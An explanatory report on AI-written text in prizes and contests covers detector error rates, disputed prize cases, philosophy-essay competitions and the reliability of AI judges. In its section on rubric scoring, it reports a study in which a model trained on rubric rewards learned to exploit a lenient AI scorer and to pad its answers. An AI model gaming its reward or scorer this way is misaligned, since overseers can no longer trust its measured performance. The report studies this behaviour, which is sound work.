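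The investigators established from the drafts and timestamps that Kundizeza had worked on the story for a total of 27 hours (NPR, *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*, 2026). On 11 November the organisers announced that the award stood. They will now require AI declarations from publishers who submit stories and from all shortlisted writers (Mutsaka, *Caine Prize Clears Zimbabwean Author of AI Writing Allegations*, 2026).

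The Atlantic did not withdraw its article. It told NPR that one of the most accurate detectors had rated this story almost entirely AI-written and all 25 previous winners entirely human-written, and that it was in the public interest to raise the possibility that the detector was right.

If Pangram regularly mistook African literary English for machine prose, it would probably have flagged some of the earlier winners too. But 25 correct results don't rule out occasional errors. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged 5 per cent of such stories, there would be about a 28 per cent chance that it flagged none of the 25.

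### The worry about bias

The accused authors NPR names, Nazir, Kundizeza and the Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien, are not white. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, told NPR that racism was involved. Kundizeza called the accusations a form of gatekeeping and pointed out that The Atlantic had never covered the prize before.

Bias could come from the software or from the people who use it. A 2023 study by a Stanford researcher found that many detectors wrongly flagged English by non-native speakers. The study predates Pangram, and NPR reports that most studies of Pangram have found no such errors. However, a detector that is equally accurate for everyone can still lead to unequal accusations. If people mostly check prizes won by black and Asian writers, most of the undeclared AI use they find, and most of the detector's mistakes, will involve those writers. Showing whether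 this happened would require a record of every text people checked, including those they never mentioned.

### What an AI detector measures

An AI detector compares the wording of a text with patterns in human and machine writing, so it cannot show directly how the text was produced. Pangram is a neural network trained to classify text as human or AI. Epoch AI explains that Pangram's developers also use "hard-negative mining", in which they find human texts that the network wrongly flags and train it further on them. GPTZero, a competitor, relies partly on how surprising the word choices are and how much the surprise varies, since models tend to choose predictable words.

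Pangram divides a long text into segments, estimates the probability that each is AI-written, and combines the results into a label for the whole text (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, 2025). People easily misread the percentages that come with these labels. "100% AI" means that the software classified all of the text as AI-written, not that the text is certain to be AI-written.

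Detectors also have trouble distinguishing text written by AI from text edited by AI. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), researchers took human-written summaries of scientific papers published between 2013 and 2015, years before ChatGPT's release, and had AI edit them lightly. Pangram flagged none of the originals but 64 per cent of the edited versions. A novelist who asked a chatbot to polish a finished story might get much the same label as someone who asked it for the whole story. This possibility does not match the accounts of Nazir and Kundizeza, who both deny using AI at all, but it limits what a flag can show about a model's ability.

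### How often Pangram is wrong

An AI detector's false-positive rate is the share of human texts it wrongly flags as AI, and its false-negative rate is the share of AI texts it misses. Making a detector more cautious about flagging texts lowers its false-positive rate but usually raises its false-negative rate.

Independent tests have found very few false positives from Pangram:

- Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared several detectors on texts that included excerpts from novels. Pangram was the only one that could keep false positives to 0.5 per cent or less without losing accuracy.
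- Epoch AI collected 495 passages by known authors from before 2022, including 165 from short fiction, and Pangram flagged none. Another detector, Originality.ai, wrongly flagged 16 of the 165 fiction passages.
- For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), researchers ran 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts through Pangram, which flagged one.
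- *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports two flags among 20,100 older web pages.

Desai and colleagues found no false positives in 9,687 human documents, although one of them works for Pangram's developer.

A result of zero errors still leaves some uncertainty about Pangram's true false-positive rate. If that rate were 1.8 per cent on short fiction, Pangram would still flag none of Epoch AI's 165 fiction passages as AI-written about 5 per cent of the time. The corresponding rate for the 9,687 documents is only 0.03 per cent, but those include student essays, news and peer reviews as well as fiction. The evidence that Pangram rarely errs is therefore stronger for writing in general than for literary short stories.

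The researchers also had to use mostly old texts, because those are the only ones they can be sure people wrote. Their results therefore don't show how often Pangram wrongly flags people who have read a lot of chatbot prose and picked up its habits. Testing newer texts does not solve this problem. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged 14.9 per cent of abstracts from 2023 to 2025, but some of their authors had probably used AI, so nobody can say how many of these flags were mistakes.

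False negatives are more common, especially when a user tries to avoid detection. Epoch AI had three models write passages from a simple prompt, and Pangram caught all 297. When the models had five samples of an author's work to imitate, Pangram missed 10 per cent overall, though only one of the 99 fiction passages. In the study of scientific writing, it missed 26.5 to 45.2 per cent of AI-rewritten abstracts, depending on the field. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that an author didn't use AI, especially to rewrite their own draft.

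A second detector is of limited help. In the newspaper study, GPTZero labelled 108 of 500 articles human after Pangram had labelled all 500 AI. It disagreed with Pangram on only 10 of another 500 articles, which Pangram had labelled human. Nobody knew who had written the articles, so the disagreements don't show which detector was wrong.

### The chance that a flagged winner used AI

Pangram's advertised false-positive rate of one in 10,000 is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags. A prize organiser with a flagged text wants to know the chance that a person wrote it, which also depends on how many authors use AI. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, veryfineprint mistakenly explains the advertised rate as the chance that a flagged author is innocent.

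If AI wrote 1,000 of 10,000 stories, a detector that catches 97 per cent of AI stories and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of human ones would flag 970 AI stories and 9 human ones. A flagged story would then have a 99.1 per cent chance of being by AI. If AI wrote only 100 of the 10,000, the same detector would flag 97 AI stories and about 10 human ones. That chance would fall to 91 per cent, and about one flagged author in eleven would be someone who did not use AI.

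Bayes' theorem expresses the calculation as a formula. If p is the share of stories by AI, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false-positive rate, then

P(AI, given a flag) = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p)).

With s fixed at 97 per cent, the results are as follows:

| False-positive rate | 1% of stories by AI | 10% by AI | 35% by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
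| 0.1% | 91% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 49% | 92% | 98% |
| 10% | 9% | 52% | 84% |

The bottom row is close to Originality.ai's error rate on fiction in Epoch AI's test. If a tenth of the stories are by AI, a story flagged by such a detector is only slightly more likely than not to be one of them. The top two rows are closer to Pangram's results, and at those error rates a flag is strong evidence unless AI use is rare.

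Nobody knows which column applies to the Commonwealth or Caine prizes. Judges of an essay competition run by the African bank UBA estimated that 35 to 40 per cent of more than 12,000 entries showed signs of AI, but this was an impression, and a school or public essay contest may attract more AI use than a literary prize. When people check only the winners, the share of AI stories among winners also matters more than the share among entries, and it could be far lower if judges usually reject AI stories.

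Even with a very good detector, false accusations become likely when people check enough texts. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, checking 2,000 human-written stories would produce about two false flags. A reader who saw only one of those results would find it as damning as a correct one. The calculation also leaves out anything known about a particular author, such as whether their drafts survive.

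### Draft history as evidence

Draft history, such as saved versions, timestamps, notes and emails, records how a text developed. It is more direct evidence of authorship than a detector's score, which is based on the style of the finished text. A chatbot is unlikely to have produced a story in a minute if the file shows the story growing over weeks, with abandoned sentences and changes of plan. Emails to an editor are especially useful because the author can't later alter the editor's copy.

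But drafts can be misleading too. Someone could retype a chatbot's story by hand, or ask for several versions and save them on different days. The hours recorded in a document may include time when it was open but nobody was writing. An honest author, meanwhile, may have deleted old drafts or written on paper. Nazir's habit of dictating to his phone could add short passages all at once, which might look like pasting. Twenty-seven hours is consistent with a person writing a short story, but an investigator would learn more from how the sentences changed during that time.

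Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir* won the Prix du Roman Fnac, awarded by the French retail chain Fnac, on 21 September 2026. Its jury of 400 booksellers and 400 Fnac members considered more than 250 novels, according to ActuaLitté's *C'était ça ou mourir, de Thélyson Orélien, lauréat du Prix du roman* (2026). Entrevue's *Prix Goncourt 2026* (2026) reports that the same day, an anonymous account published results from the AI detector Pangram that suggested AI had written much of the book. Orélien replied that he had never used AI to produce texts. The Académie Goncourt, which awards France's leading literary prize, soon dropped the novel from its list, citing plagiarism in his other writings as well as analyses of the novel's text.

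Orélien's Canadian publisher, Boréal, supported him at first. Solym (2026), in *Thélyson Orélien*, reports that Boréal gathered his working drafts and commissioned an outside analysis, which found traces of AI-related tags in the metadata of some documents. Boréal then ended its relationship with him, although it said it could not determine how far AI had contributed to the novel. Orélien maintained that the story was his and said he had used digital tools for historical research and translation. As of 23 October, Fnac had not withdrawn the prize and still planned to consult members of the jury.

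The novel's drafts contained evidence that AI tools had been involved in work on the text, but not that a model had written it, so the novel still can't count as an AI win. The case also makes the reviews in favour of Nazir and Kundizeza somewhat more credible, because it shows that examining drafts can lead to a finding that an author and a publisher don't want.

When a detector flags a story but a review of the author's drafts clears it, the chance that the author used AI depends on how often such reviews clear people who did. In the earlier example, a flag gives a 99.1 per cent chance of AI. Suppose a review then clears 95 per cent of innocent authors. If it also clears 5 per cent of those who used AI, the chance of AI after a cleared review falls to about 85 per cent. If it clears only one in 1,000 of those who used AI, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Researchers have measured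 Pangram's error rates many times, but there appears to be no comparable test of draft reviews. The calculation also assumes that the two methods make mistakes independently, and these figures are not estimates for any of the authors named here.

Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could ask some writers to write stories unaided and pay others to use AI and fake the drafts, then see whether investigators could tell who had used AI.

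### What an undeclared win can show

The value of an undeclared win as evidence of AI's ability depends almost entirely on whether a model wrote the story, which is in dispute. If one did, the result could be impressive, because at least seven people read each Commonwealth winner and the five regional winners came from 7,806 entries. Even Qureshi, who was certain about the origin of "The Serpent in the Grove", did not think the story was particularly good, and he argued that no AI had yet produced a wonderful story or poem.

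Even proof that an author had used AI would leave it unclear how much credit the model deserved. The author might have written the story and asked a model to improve the grammar, or rejected fifty AI-written stories before choosing one. A single AI win also would not show that AI stories were better than the other entries, because it could happen by chance if enough of the entries were AI-written. If AI wrote a tenth of the entries and these were exactly as likely to win as the others, at least one of the five regional winners would be by AI about 41 per cent of the time.

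The detector's results may be stronger evidence about groups of winners than about any one author. A research scientist at Pangram said that no Commonwealth winners before 2025 appeared to be AI-written, according to Scroll.in. Pangram flagged two winning stories from 2025 as possibly AI-generated, and labelled two from 2026 fully AI and a third partly AI. Even with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, two or more of five human-written stories would get a full AI label in only about one in 1,000 contests, if the mistakes were independent.

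This pattern is hard to explain by random error alone, and it is some evidence that AI has begun to affect the prose of prize-winning stories. How is unclear, since some writers may have used AI to polish their own work, or absorbed its style from reading. Pangram's mistakes may also not be independent, because one panel chooses all five winners and may favour a style that Pangram misclassifies. The comparison with earlier years also comes from the company that sells the detector.

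The foundation, which had access to drafts that Pangram did not, reviewed the 2026 winners and reached the opposite conclusion. On current evidence, neither the Commonwealth nor the Caine result can count as a win for AI.

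## The AI Philosophy Competition

The AI Philosophy Competition accepts only essays that are primarily AI-generated, so its organisers don't have to worry about undeclared AI use. Philosophers Zachary Goodsell, of the National University of Singapore, and Elliott Thornley launched the competition in 2026 to find out how good AI is at philosophy. Forethought Research, which studies how the world can prepare for advanced AI, funded it. Entries closed on 31 October, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

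The competition tests what the Conceptual Reasoning Index leaves out, the writing of philosophy, by putting whole essays in front of experts.

### What entrants had to submit

Each entrant could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic, with a methodology report explaining how each essay was produced. The rules allowed some human guidance. The organisers named 12 philosophers as judges and said more would follow. The 12 include David Chalmers, known for his work on consciousness; Hilary Greaves, who works on ethics and decision theory; and the metaphysician Cian Dorr.

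The top three prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. The judges can divide another $5,000 among entrants with creative methods, so nearly half of the $11,000 total rewards how entrants got a model to do philosophy rather than the essay itself.

Autonomous AI agents could also enter, but only with a "human custodian" who gave a real name and email address. Under the competition's FAQ, which Weinberg (2026) quotes in *A Request from an AI*, this person could handle the submission without counting as the essay's philosophical author. Academic journals do not separate the two roles. Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, reports that journals agree almost unanimously that an AI system cannot be an author, on the grounds that it lacks accountability and cannot approve a paper's final version.

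In October, Justin Weinberg, who edits the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, received an email from an AI agent called Clips, which had produced a roughly 2,300-word essay but had no custodian. According to the essay's methodology note, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had written it in a single session, without any premises supplied by a human. Weinberg's first thought was that someone might be tricking him. He asked Clips about its origins but could not rule out a trick from the answers.

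The judges have much the same problem with every methodology report. A dishonest entrant in this contest gains by hiding human help, whereas in most contests the gain comes from hiding AI help. A good philosopher could work out an argument, have a model write it up, and report only a short prompt. An AI detector might expose an entrant who wrote the whole essay by hand, but not one who supplied the ideas and had a model write the sentences.

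The organisers could check a report by repeating the method it describes. If someone claims that a model wrote the winning essay from a two-line prompt, they can give that model the same prompt 20 times and check whether any of the results are nearly as good. They could also try the method on a new question to see whether it works in general or produced one lucky essay.

### Why philosophy is hard to judge

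In *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, Cotton-Barratt describes philosophy as trying to find answers by thinking things through, without being able to observe them. Judges cannot wait to see which essay on free will was right, as they could with a forecast. Experts also disagree about the answers. Chalmers, for example, has argued that physical facts cannot fully explain consciousness, and many philosophers of mind think he is wrong. If judges chose essays by their conclusions, the result would depend on who was judging, so they have to reward the quality, originality and clarity of the argument instead.

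Software can check whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes Pensatura, a prototype that coordinates AI tasks to investigate a philosophical question. It records each argument's premises and how they are supposed to support the conclusion, and it uses Lean, a program for checking formal proofs, on arguments that someone has translated into logic. For example, Lean could confirm that if everything that processes information is conscious, and a thermostat processes information, then a thermostat is conscious. It couldn't check whether everything that processes information is conscious, which is what philosophers would argue about, or whether the formal version meant the same as the original English.

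Originality is difficult to assess because a judge may not know the earlier work that an essay draws on. The philosopher Bradford Saad was a judge in the 2024 contest that Cotton-Barratt ran with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, he discusses an essay that drew on the Rationalist community, an online movement interested in reasoning and AI. He had already encountered many of the ideas he found interesting in Rationalist writing. He suspected that he would have greatly overestimated the essay's originality if he had been as unfamiliar with that writing as many academic philosophers are. The risk is greater with a language model, which is trained on far more text than any judge could read. It may reproduce an argument from an obscure article, and the judge may think the argument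 is new. A large committee with varied specialities should catch more of these cases than a small one.

Judges may also change their minds about what counts as philosophy. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a three-year study in which Meng and colleagues interviewed 16 philosophers and asked them to assess anonymised answers to philosophical questions. As the philosophers became more familiar with generative AI, they gave it more credit for formal competence but also drew a sharper boundary around what they considered genuinely philosophical thinking.

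The philosophers may have kept changing their criteria so that no AI answer could ever qualify. Or seeing a lot of fluent but shallow text may have taught them that fluency was never what they valued. The study is too small to show which explanation is right, but in either case a committee's standard could change from one year's competition to the next. The 2028 winner might then be a much better essay than the 2027 winner but receive the same praise.

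### What first prize would show

One objection to the competition is that comparing AI essays with each other doesn't show how good any of them are, because one will be the best even if all of them are bad.

The judges have spent years reading, refereeing and marking philosophy, so they can compare an AI essay with the human work they remember. That should be enough for rough judgments, such as whether an essay is at the level of an undergraduate, a doctoral student or a leading journal. Finer judgments are less reliable, because judges may compare the essay with the best papers they know, or with the last weak one they refereed. The ranking alone also won't show which level the winning essay reached, so a written verdict on whether a good journal should publish it would be more informative.

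The judges also know that every essay came mostly from AI, which could affect their assessments. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) presents an argument that expert authorship is evidence that a view is worth thinking about, even if a model could have produced the same text. In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue that a referee should still recommend a superb paper after learning that AI generated all of it.

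These positions conflict less than they seem to. Authorship is useful when a busy reader is deciding what to read, because it is quick to check and gives some evidence of quality. It matters much less after an expert has worked through the argument. The competition's judges have agreed to do that work, so Eva and colleagues' advice suits them better, at least for the essays they read closely.

How much credit the model deserves depends on what "some human guidance" covers. In August 2026 the journal Philosophy & Public Affairs knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. Goldstein says in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he worked with the model the way a "heavy-handed supervisor" works with a doctoral student in some fields. He supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and edited some of the prose.

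Claude wrote most of the words in that article, but choosing a thesis worth defending is a large part of doing philosophy, and the part most closely related to the "taste" that Greenblatt thinks is improving slowly. If an essay made this way won the competition, it would show what a professional philosopher can do with a model. An essay from a brief prompt that named no topic would be much better evidence of the model's own ability, even if it finished third.

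Each entrant can submit up to three essays but can write any number of drafts, so a winning essay may be the best of a hundred, as with the Hoshi Award. If another model chose which essays to submit, the whole process would be automatic and the result more impressive.

### What two contests for human authors rewarded

Open Philanthropy (2023), a large grant-making organisation, offered $225,000 for six essays in its AI Worldviews Contest. One of its two questions was how likely artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less) is to arrive by 2043. The other was about the risk of catastrophe from such AI.

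The judges looked for essays that changed or clarified a panellist's beliefs. An essay could do this by changing the panellist's estimate or their confidence in it, clarifying a concept, or identifying a point that a disagreement depended on.

Judges can observe in themselves whether an essay meets this criterion, but the result depends on what they believed beforehand. An excellent essay changes nothing for a judge who has already heard its argument, while a mediocre one may have a large effect on someone who hasn't. An essay can also change a judge's beliefs through a persuasive mistake.

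The organisers acknowledged that a different panel might have chosen different winners. A staff member later said that the winning essays, taken together, had not moved the judges' views very much. One winning essay was about what interest rates imply about AI. A reader who had published a rebuttal of it still stood by the rebuttal and was puzzled that the judges had rated the essay so highly.

AI Impacts used broader criteria for its contest on automating wisdom and philosophy. Cotton-Barratt lists four: whether the entry addressed an important part of the subject, whether it had good analysis or valuable new ideas, whether it was clear, succinct and appropriately confident, and whether the judges were excited to see others build on it. As far as feasible, judges for the main prizes were not to know who had written the entries.

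The "or" in the second criterion allowed essays with nearly opposite strengths to win prizes. Rudolf Laine won $7,000 for an essay arguing that much of wisdom comes from applying the stored results of past experience rather than working out each problem afresh. Linh Chi Nguyen, one of the judges, found that whenever an objection came to mind, the essay almost always dealt with it or at least noted it within a few paragraphs, but thought the essay lacked a big original idea. Thane Ruthenis won $6,000 for an essay that Nguyen thought asserted many claims without arguing for them and should be read very critically. Nguyen still supported a top prize for it because some of its ideas might be both true and important.

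An essay with the virtues Nguyen saw in Laine's would probably be easier for current models to write. They can list objections and reply to them at length, though the replies may be weak. An AI essay could therefore do well with a committee that values care and badly with one that values bold ideas. If the AI Philosophy Competition's judges explain their choices as fully as AI Impacts did, readers can tell which kind of ability the winner showed.

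The judges of that contest also disagreed about substance. David Manley disputed Laine's central claim and argued that wise judgments depend more on reasoning that people can follow and check. The organisers had planned prizes of $10,000 and $5,000 for first and second place, but divided the money more evenly to reflect the judges' assessments. This suggests that the judges didn't think one essay was much better than the rest.

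AI Impacts received 90 entries, only one of which was "obviously just the work of an LLM". The contest allowed AI help if entrants disclosed it, so some of the other 89 may also have contained a lot of machine text. The obvious entry's failure is weak evidence about the models of 2026, because it came from a 2024 model and a skilled user would have hidden its origin better. In a prize-winning essay, *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, Noichl doubted that systems like the best of that time could independently produce philosophy interesting to people, but argued that they were already useful for organising the philosophical literature.

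### Has an AI essay officially beaten human essays?

As of early December 2026, no essay written wholly by AI appears to have officially won an open prize against human entrants. AI has done better in fiction, where a mostly machine-written novel won the AlphaPolis fantasy award in 2025.

This absence is only weak evidence about ability, because few people have openly tried and anyone who secretly won with an AI essay would have good reason to keep quiet. Some organisers design their contests to be hard for models. *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, the announcement of a $20,000 contest in 2026, allows entrants to use models for research, but the organiser chose questions that models had answered unsatisfyingly. A win there for a wholly AI-written essay would therefore be notable.

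ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, announced the results of its own essay contest in December 2026. The organisers approved 67 of 379 pitches, received 57 finished essays and gave prizes to 25 of them. They found the contrast between very human writing and very AI-like writing "jarring and obvious", but this does not rule out AI writing that they mistook for a person's. Even a prize for an essay confirmed to be AI-written would have been weak evidence of AI progress, because 44 per cent of the finished essays won something.

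The article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* is closer to an official success for AI in philosophy, although the journal knew about Claude's role and treated publication as an experiment. Later that month, the journal banned AI-authored content (Daily Nous, *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*). Judging AI philosophy by its published articles also requires knowing how many were submitted. Weinberg (2026) notes in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals. If journals reject hundreds of these for every one they accept, the accepted ones give a misleading picture of typical AI philosophy.

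### A stronger design

A better test would mix AI essays with human ones and have experts judge them blind. An early experiment did something similar with short answers. The Splintered Mind's *Results* (2022) describes how researchers trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on most of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings, with his permission. They then asked both Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions. Eva and colleagues cite experts' difficulty telling Dennett's answers from the model's.

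But that experiment tested resemblance, and an essay contest needs to test quality. An AI's essay could be mediocre and still pass for a person's, or be excellent and still recognisably machine-written. The judges should therefore say which essay is better, and separately guess which one an AI wrote. If they preferred the essays they believed were human, regardless of who wrote them, that would be a sign of prejudice.

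The choice of human essays matters as much as the choice of model. *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold, proposed that judges compare AI ideas with ideas from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy without knowing which were which. A commenter pointed out that the organiser could favour the AI by picking uninspiring entries or summarising them badly, and suggested that each judge choose and summarise ideas for the next judge. For essays, the organisers could pay established philosophers to answer questions nobody had seen in advance. A model would answer the same questions at the same length, using instructions fixed beforehand, and the organisers would submit its first attempt. Other philosophers could work with the model, which would show how much human guidance adds.

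The organisers should also publish the judging criteria before anyone reads an essay. Otherwise, judges who start to suspect that an essay is machine-written can decide that its strengths were never important. Meng and colleagues' study makes this a natural worry.

First place would still be a poor measure, because a single win can easily be luck. Pairwise comparisons give much more information. Suppose judges compare 40 pairs, each with one AI essay and one human essay on the same question. If the AI and human essays are equally good, the AI essays will win 26 or more pairs only about 4 per cent of the time, so a result that high would be reasonable evidence that the AI essays were better.

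A contest with 40 pairs could easily miss a modest difference, however. If experts really preferred the AI essay 60 per cent of the time, it would reach 26 wins in only about a third of such contests. A comparable test with 150 pairs would detect the same advantage about three times in four. Twelve judges could cover 150 pairs by reading about 25 essays each. But philosophers often disagree, so each pair would probably need more than one opinion, and the judges would then have to read several times as many essays.

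A prize planned for 2027 has some of these features. Weinberg (2026), in *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*, reports that the Marc Sanders Foundation will offer two prizes in the philosophy of mind, its traditional one and a one-time pilot that allows but doesn't require AI assistance. Entrants to the pilot must remove anything that reveals who they are, whether they used AI, or which model. Human and AI-assisted papers could therefore compete without the judges knowing which is which.

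The separate prize may weaken the human entries in that field, because philosophers who work without AI may prefer to enter the traditional competition. Authors will also label their own papers as written only by humans or with a model's assistance. One author may report help with grammar while another leaves out a long conversation in which a model suggested the main argument.

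## Essays scored by checklist: the Klara and the Sun contest

A panel of philosophers will read the essays in the AI Philosophy Competition, but a smaller contest that Will Penman ran in 2026 used a checklist instead. The only task was an academic essay about AI safety and *Klara and the Sun*, Kazuo Ishiguro's 2021 novel narrated by a robot companion. Software scored each essay against a rubric of 176 yes-or-no items that Penman had written by hand. Entrants could submit a new version every 20 hours, and Penman funded the $1,000 prize.

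Penman wanted to let people try guiding an AI more capable than themselves. Penman suspects that most people who work with AI are worse at humanities-style thinking than the models they guide, so in this contest they would have to improve essays they could not judge well. Literary scholars, by contrast, could recognise a good draft but might know less about prompting. Penman also wanted to see whether skilled guidance could produce a far better essay than the same model writes by itself.

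### What the interim figures count

About two weeks before the contest closed, Penman had published 23 essays that models wrote without an entrant's help, and together these met 92 of the 176 items. About 200 submissions from some 60 entrants had together met 138 items, including the same 92. No submission had met the remaining 38. The final totals may be higher.

These totals combine many essays. An item counts if at least one essay in the group met it, so two essays that each met a different 20 items would together have met 40. The best single submission could therefore have scored far below 138.

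A larger group of essays will usually meet more items in total, even if its essays are no better. Suppose each essay has a 2 per cent chance of meeting a given item, independently of the others. The chance that at least one essay meets it is about 37 per cent with 23 essays and about 98 per cent with 200. Penman takes the extra 46 items as a sign that entrants found ideas missing from the public AI essays. Some probably did, but another 177 unassisted AI essays might have met many of the same items. It would be fairer to pick 23 entrants at random, take one essay from each, and count the items those essays met.

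Scoring mistakes also add up across a group, as false flags do when people check many stories, so some of the 138 items may have been marked as met by mistake. But such mistakes can't be common on every item, or far fewer than 38 would have remained unmet.

Nobody met the other 38, perhaps because they require unusual insight, because the software missed essays that met them, or because they reflect interpretations that only Penman would think of. A commenter on Penman's announcement suggested that some themes were missing because the fictional robot differs too much from real AI agents.

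### How a checklist makes an essay checkable

A rubric makes an essay easier to check in four steps.

1. The organiser fixes a narrow task. Nobody could list the contents of every good philosophy essay, but someone who knows one novel well can predict much of what a good essay on it would discuss.
2. The organiser turns those predictions into separate questions. One might ask whether the essay connects Klara's faith in the Sun with her reliance on solar power (an invented example).
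3. An AI model reads each essay and answers yes or no to every question.
4. Software adds up the answers.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a general formula for the last step, which allows some items to matter more than others and some to describe faults:

score = (weight of desirable items met + weight of faults avoided) / total weight of all items.

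If the checklist includes no faults and every item is worth one point, the score is the fraction of items the essay meets.

The task still needs expert judgment, but mostly once, before any essays arrive. After that, scoring another essay takes very little work. Entrants also get an outside check they can use while revising, which essay writers usually lack. According to Greenblatt, this kind of feedback is a large part of why models do so well at software.

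### What the score misses

Most obviously, a rubric leaves out any merit its author did not foresee. A brilliant new interpretation of the novel earns no credit unless it happens to match an item. A human judge, or an expert who only has to say which of two essays is better, can still reward it.

A rubric's weights can also make one group's lead look much larger. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) examined a study in which three students of Korean language and literature scored 30 Korean argumentative essays out of 100. School students wrote six of the essays, and four AI models wrote the other 24. The AI essays averaged 71.8 points and the school students' essays 53.4. Two of the 16 criteria, correct spelling and suitably formal language, accounted for 45 per cent of the gap. All three readers gave every AI essay full marks for spelling.

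The students did best on creative content, averaging 4.4 points to the best model's 2.8. They also led on natural Korean phrasing. But the readers agreed poorly on these criteria, so it is not clear that the students' essays were better in these respects. Without the two formal criteria, the AI essays would still have led by about ten points. The sample is tiny, the models are old, and the readers guessed who had written each essay as they scored it. The study is more useful as an example of how a total score can hide where the points came from than as evidence of AI progress.

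A checklist also gives little weight to how well an essay holds together. An entrant could devote one sentence to each of 100 themes and collect many points for an essay nobody would want to read. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained a small model to answer medical questions, using rubric scores as the reward. Three leading AI models then compared its answers with those it gave before training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when they judged without it.

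On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers improved by about 1.1 points for completeness but fell by 2.9 for conciseness, 1.1 for relevance and 0.9 for factual correctness. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is the kind of criteria rubrics contain. In their rubrics, about 90 per cent of the weight was for including something, and under 9 per cent was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could be bloated or misleading.

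The trained model also exploited the mistakes of the AI that scored it. During medical training with a weak scorer, the share of newly credited items that all three leading models rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent. With a stronger scorer, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Scorers often gave credit when an answer met only half of an item, implied a point without stating it, or was just on the right topic. In the invented example above, a lenient scorer might accept an essay that mentioned Klara's faith and her solar power but never connected them.

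These results come from AI judges and from medical and scientific questions, so the numbers may not carry over to literary essays. Training also optimizes against a rubric far more than Penman's entrants did, since they averaged only three or four submissions each. But anyone who sees their score can keep the changes that raise it, whether or not the essay gets better. The entrants with the most resubmissions have the best chance of winning this way.

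### How well AI judges agree with experts

Researchers often measure agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. For *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts and an AI judge marked answers to 50 legal tasks item by item. The AI agreed with each expert on 79 per cent of items on average, and kappa was 0.589, which implies chance agreement of about 50 per cent.

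Experts also disagree with each other, so perfect agreement is the wrong target for an AI judge. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts marked AI answers to 101 professional tasks, and the kappa between them was also 0.589. GPT-4.1's kappa with the two experts averaged 0.605, and Claude Haiku 4.5's averaged 0.535. On rubrics like these, good AI judges agree with an expert about as well as a second expert does.

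Other tests of AI judges are less encouraging. For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts assessed each of 100 samples. AI judges agreed with the experts on 89 to 98 per cent of the items the experts considered unmet, but on only 22 to 49 per cent of those they considered met. These judges were too strict, whereas the weak scorer in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment was too lenient. A contest organiser therefore has to test the particular model and instructions that will score the entries.

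AI judges may agree more closely with people when checklist items are yes-or-no. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) measures agreement with macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal importance to each possible answer. AI judges scored 0.72 to 0.76 against people on yes-or-no items, and about 0.2 less when partial credit was a third option. Much of that difference could come simply from having fewer options. If all the answers are equally common, random guessing scores about 0.5 with two options and 0.33 with three.

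The content of the checklist items matters more for a literary essay. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five AI judges with three people on the same material. On a rubric whose answers the judges could largely verify, agreement between AI and people was 88 per cent as high as agreement among the people. On two rubrics that were more subjective, the figures were 58 and 66 per cent. Penman's software is therefore probably more reliable at checking whether an essay mentions an event in the novel than at judging whether it interprets the event well.

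AI judges can also agree well with human judges on average while missing minority views. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) concerns essays from the Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules did not settle a question, examiners split between several coherent interpretations, but the AI judges reproduced only the most common one. This matters for literary criticism, where an unusual interpretation may be the best thing about an essay.

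AI judges do worse when they have to mark a whole essay. For *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities, which academics had already marked for students' degrees. They tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the assignments, chose the most accurate version for each model, and tested that version on the rest.

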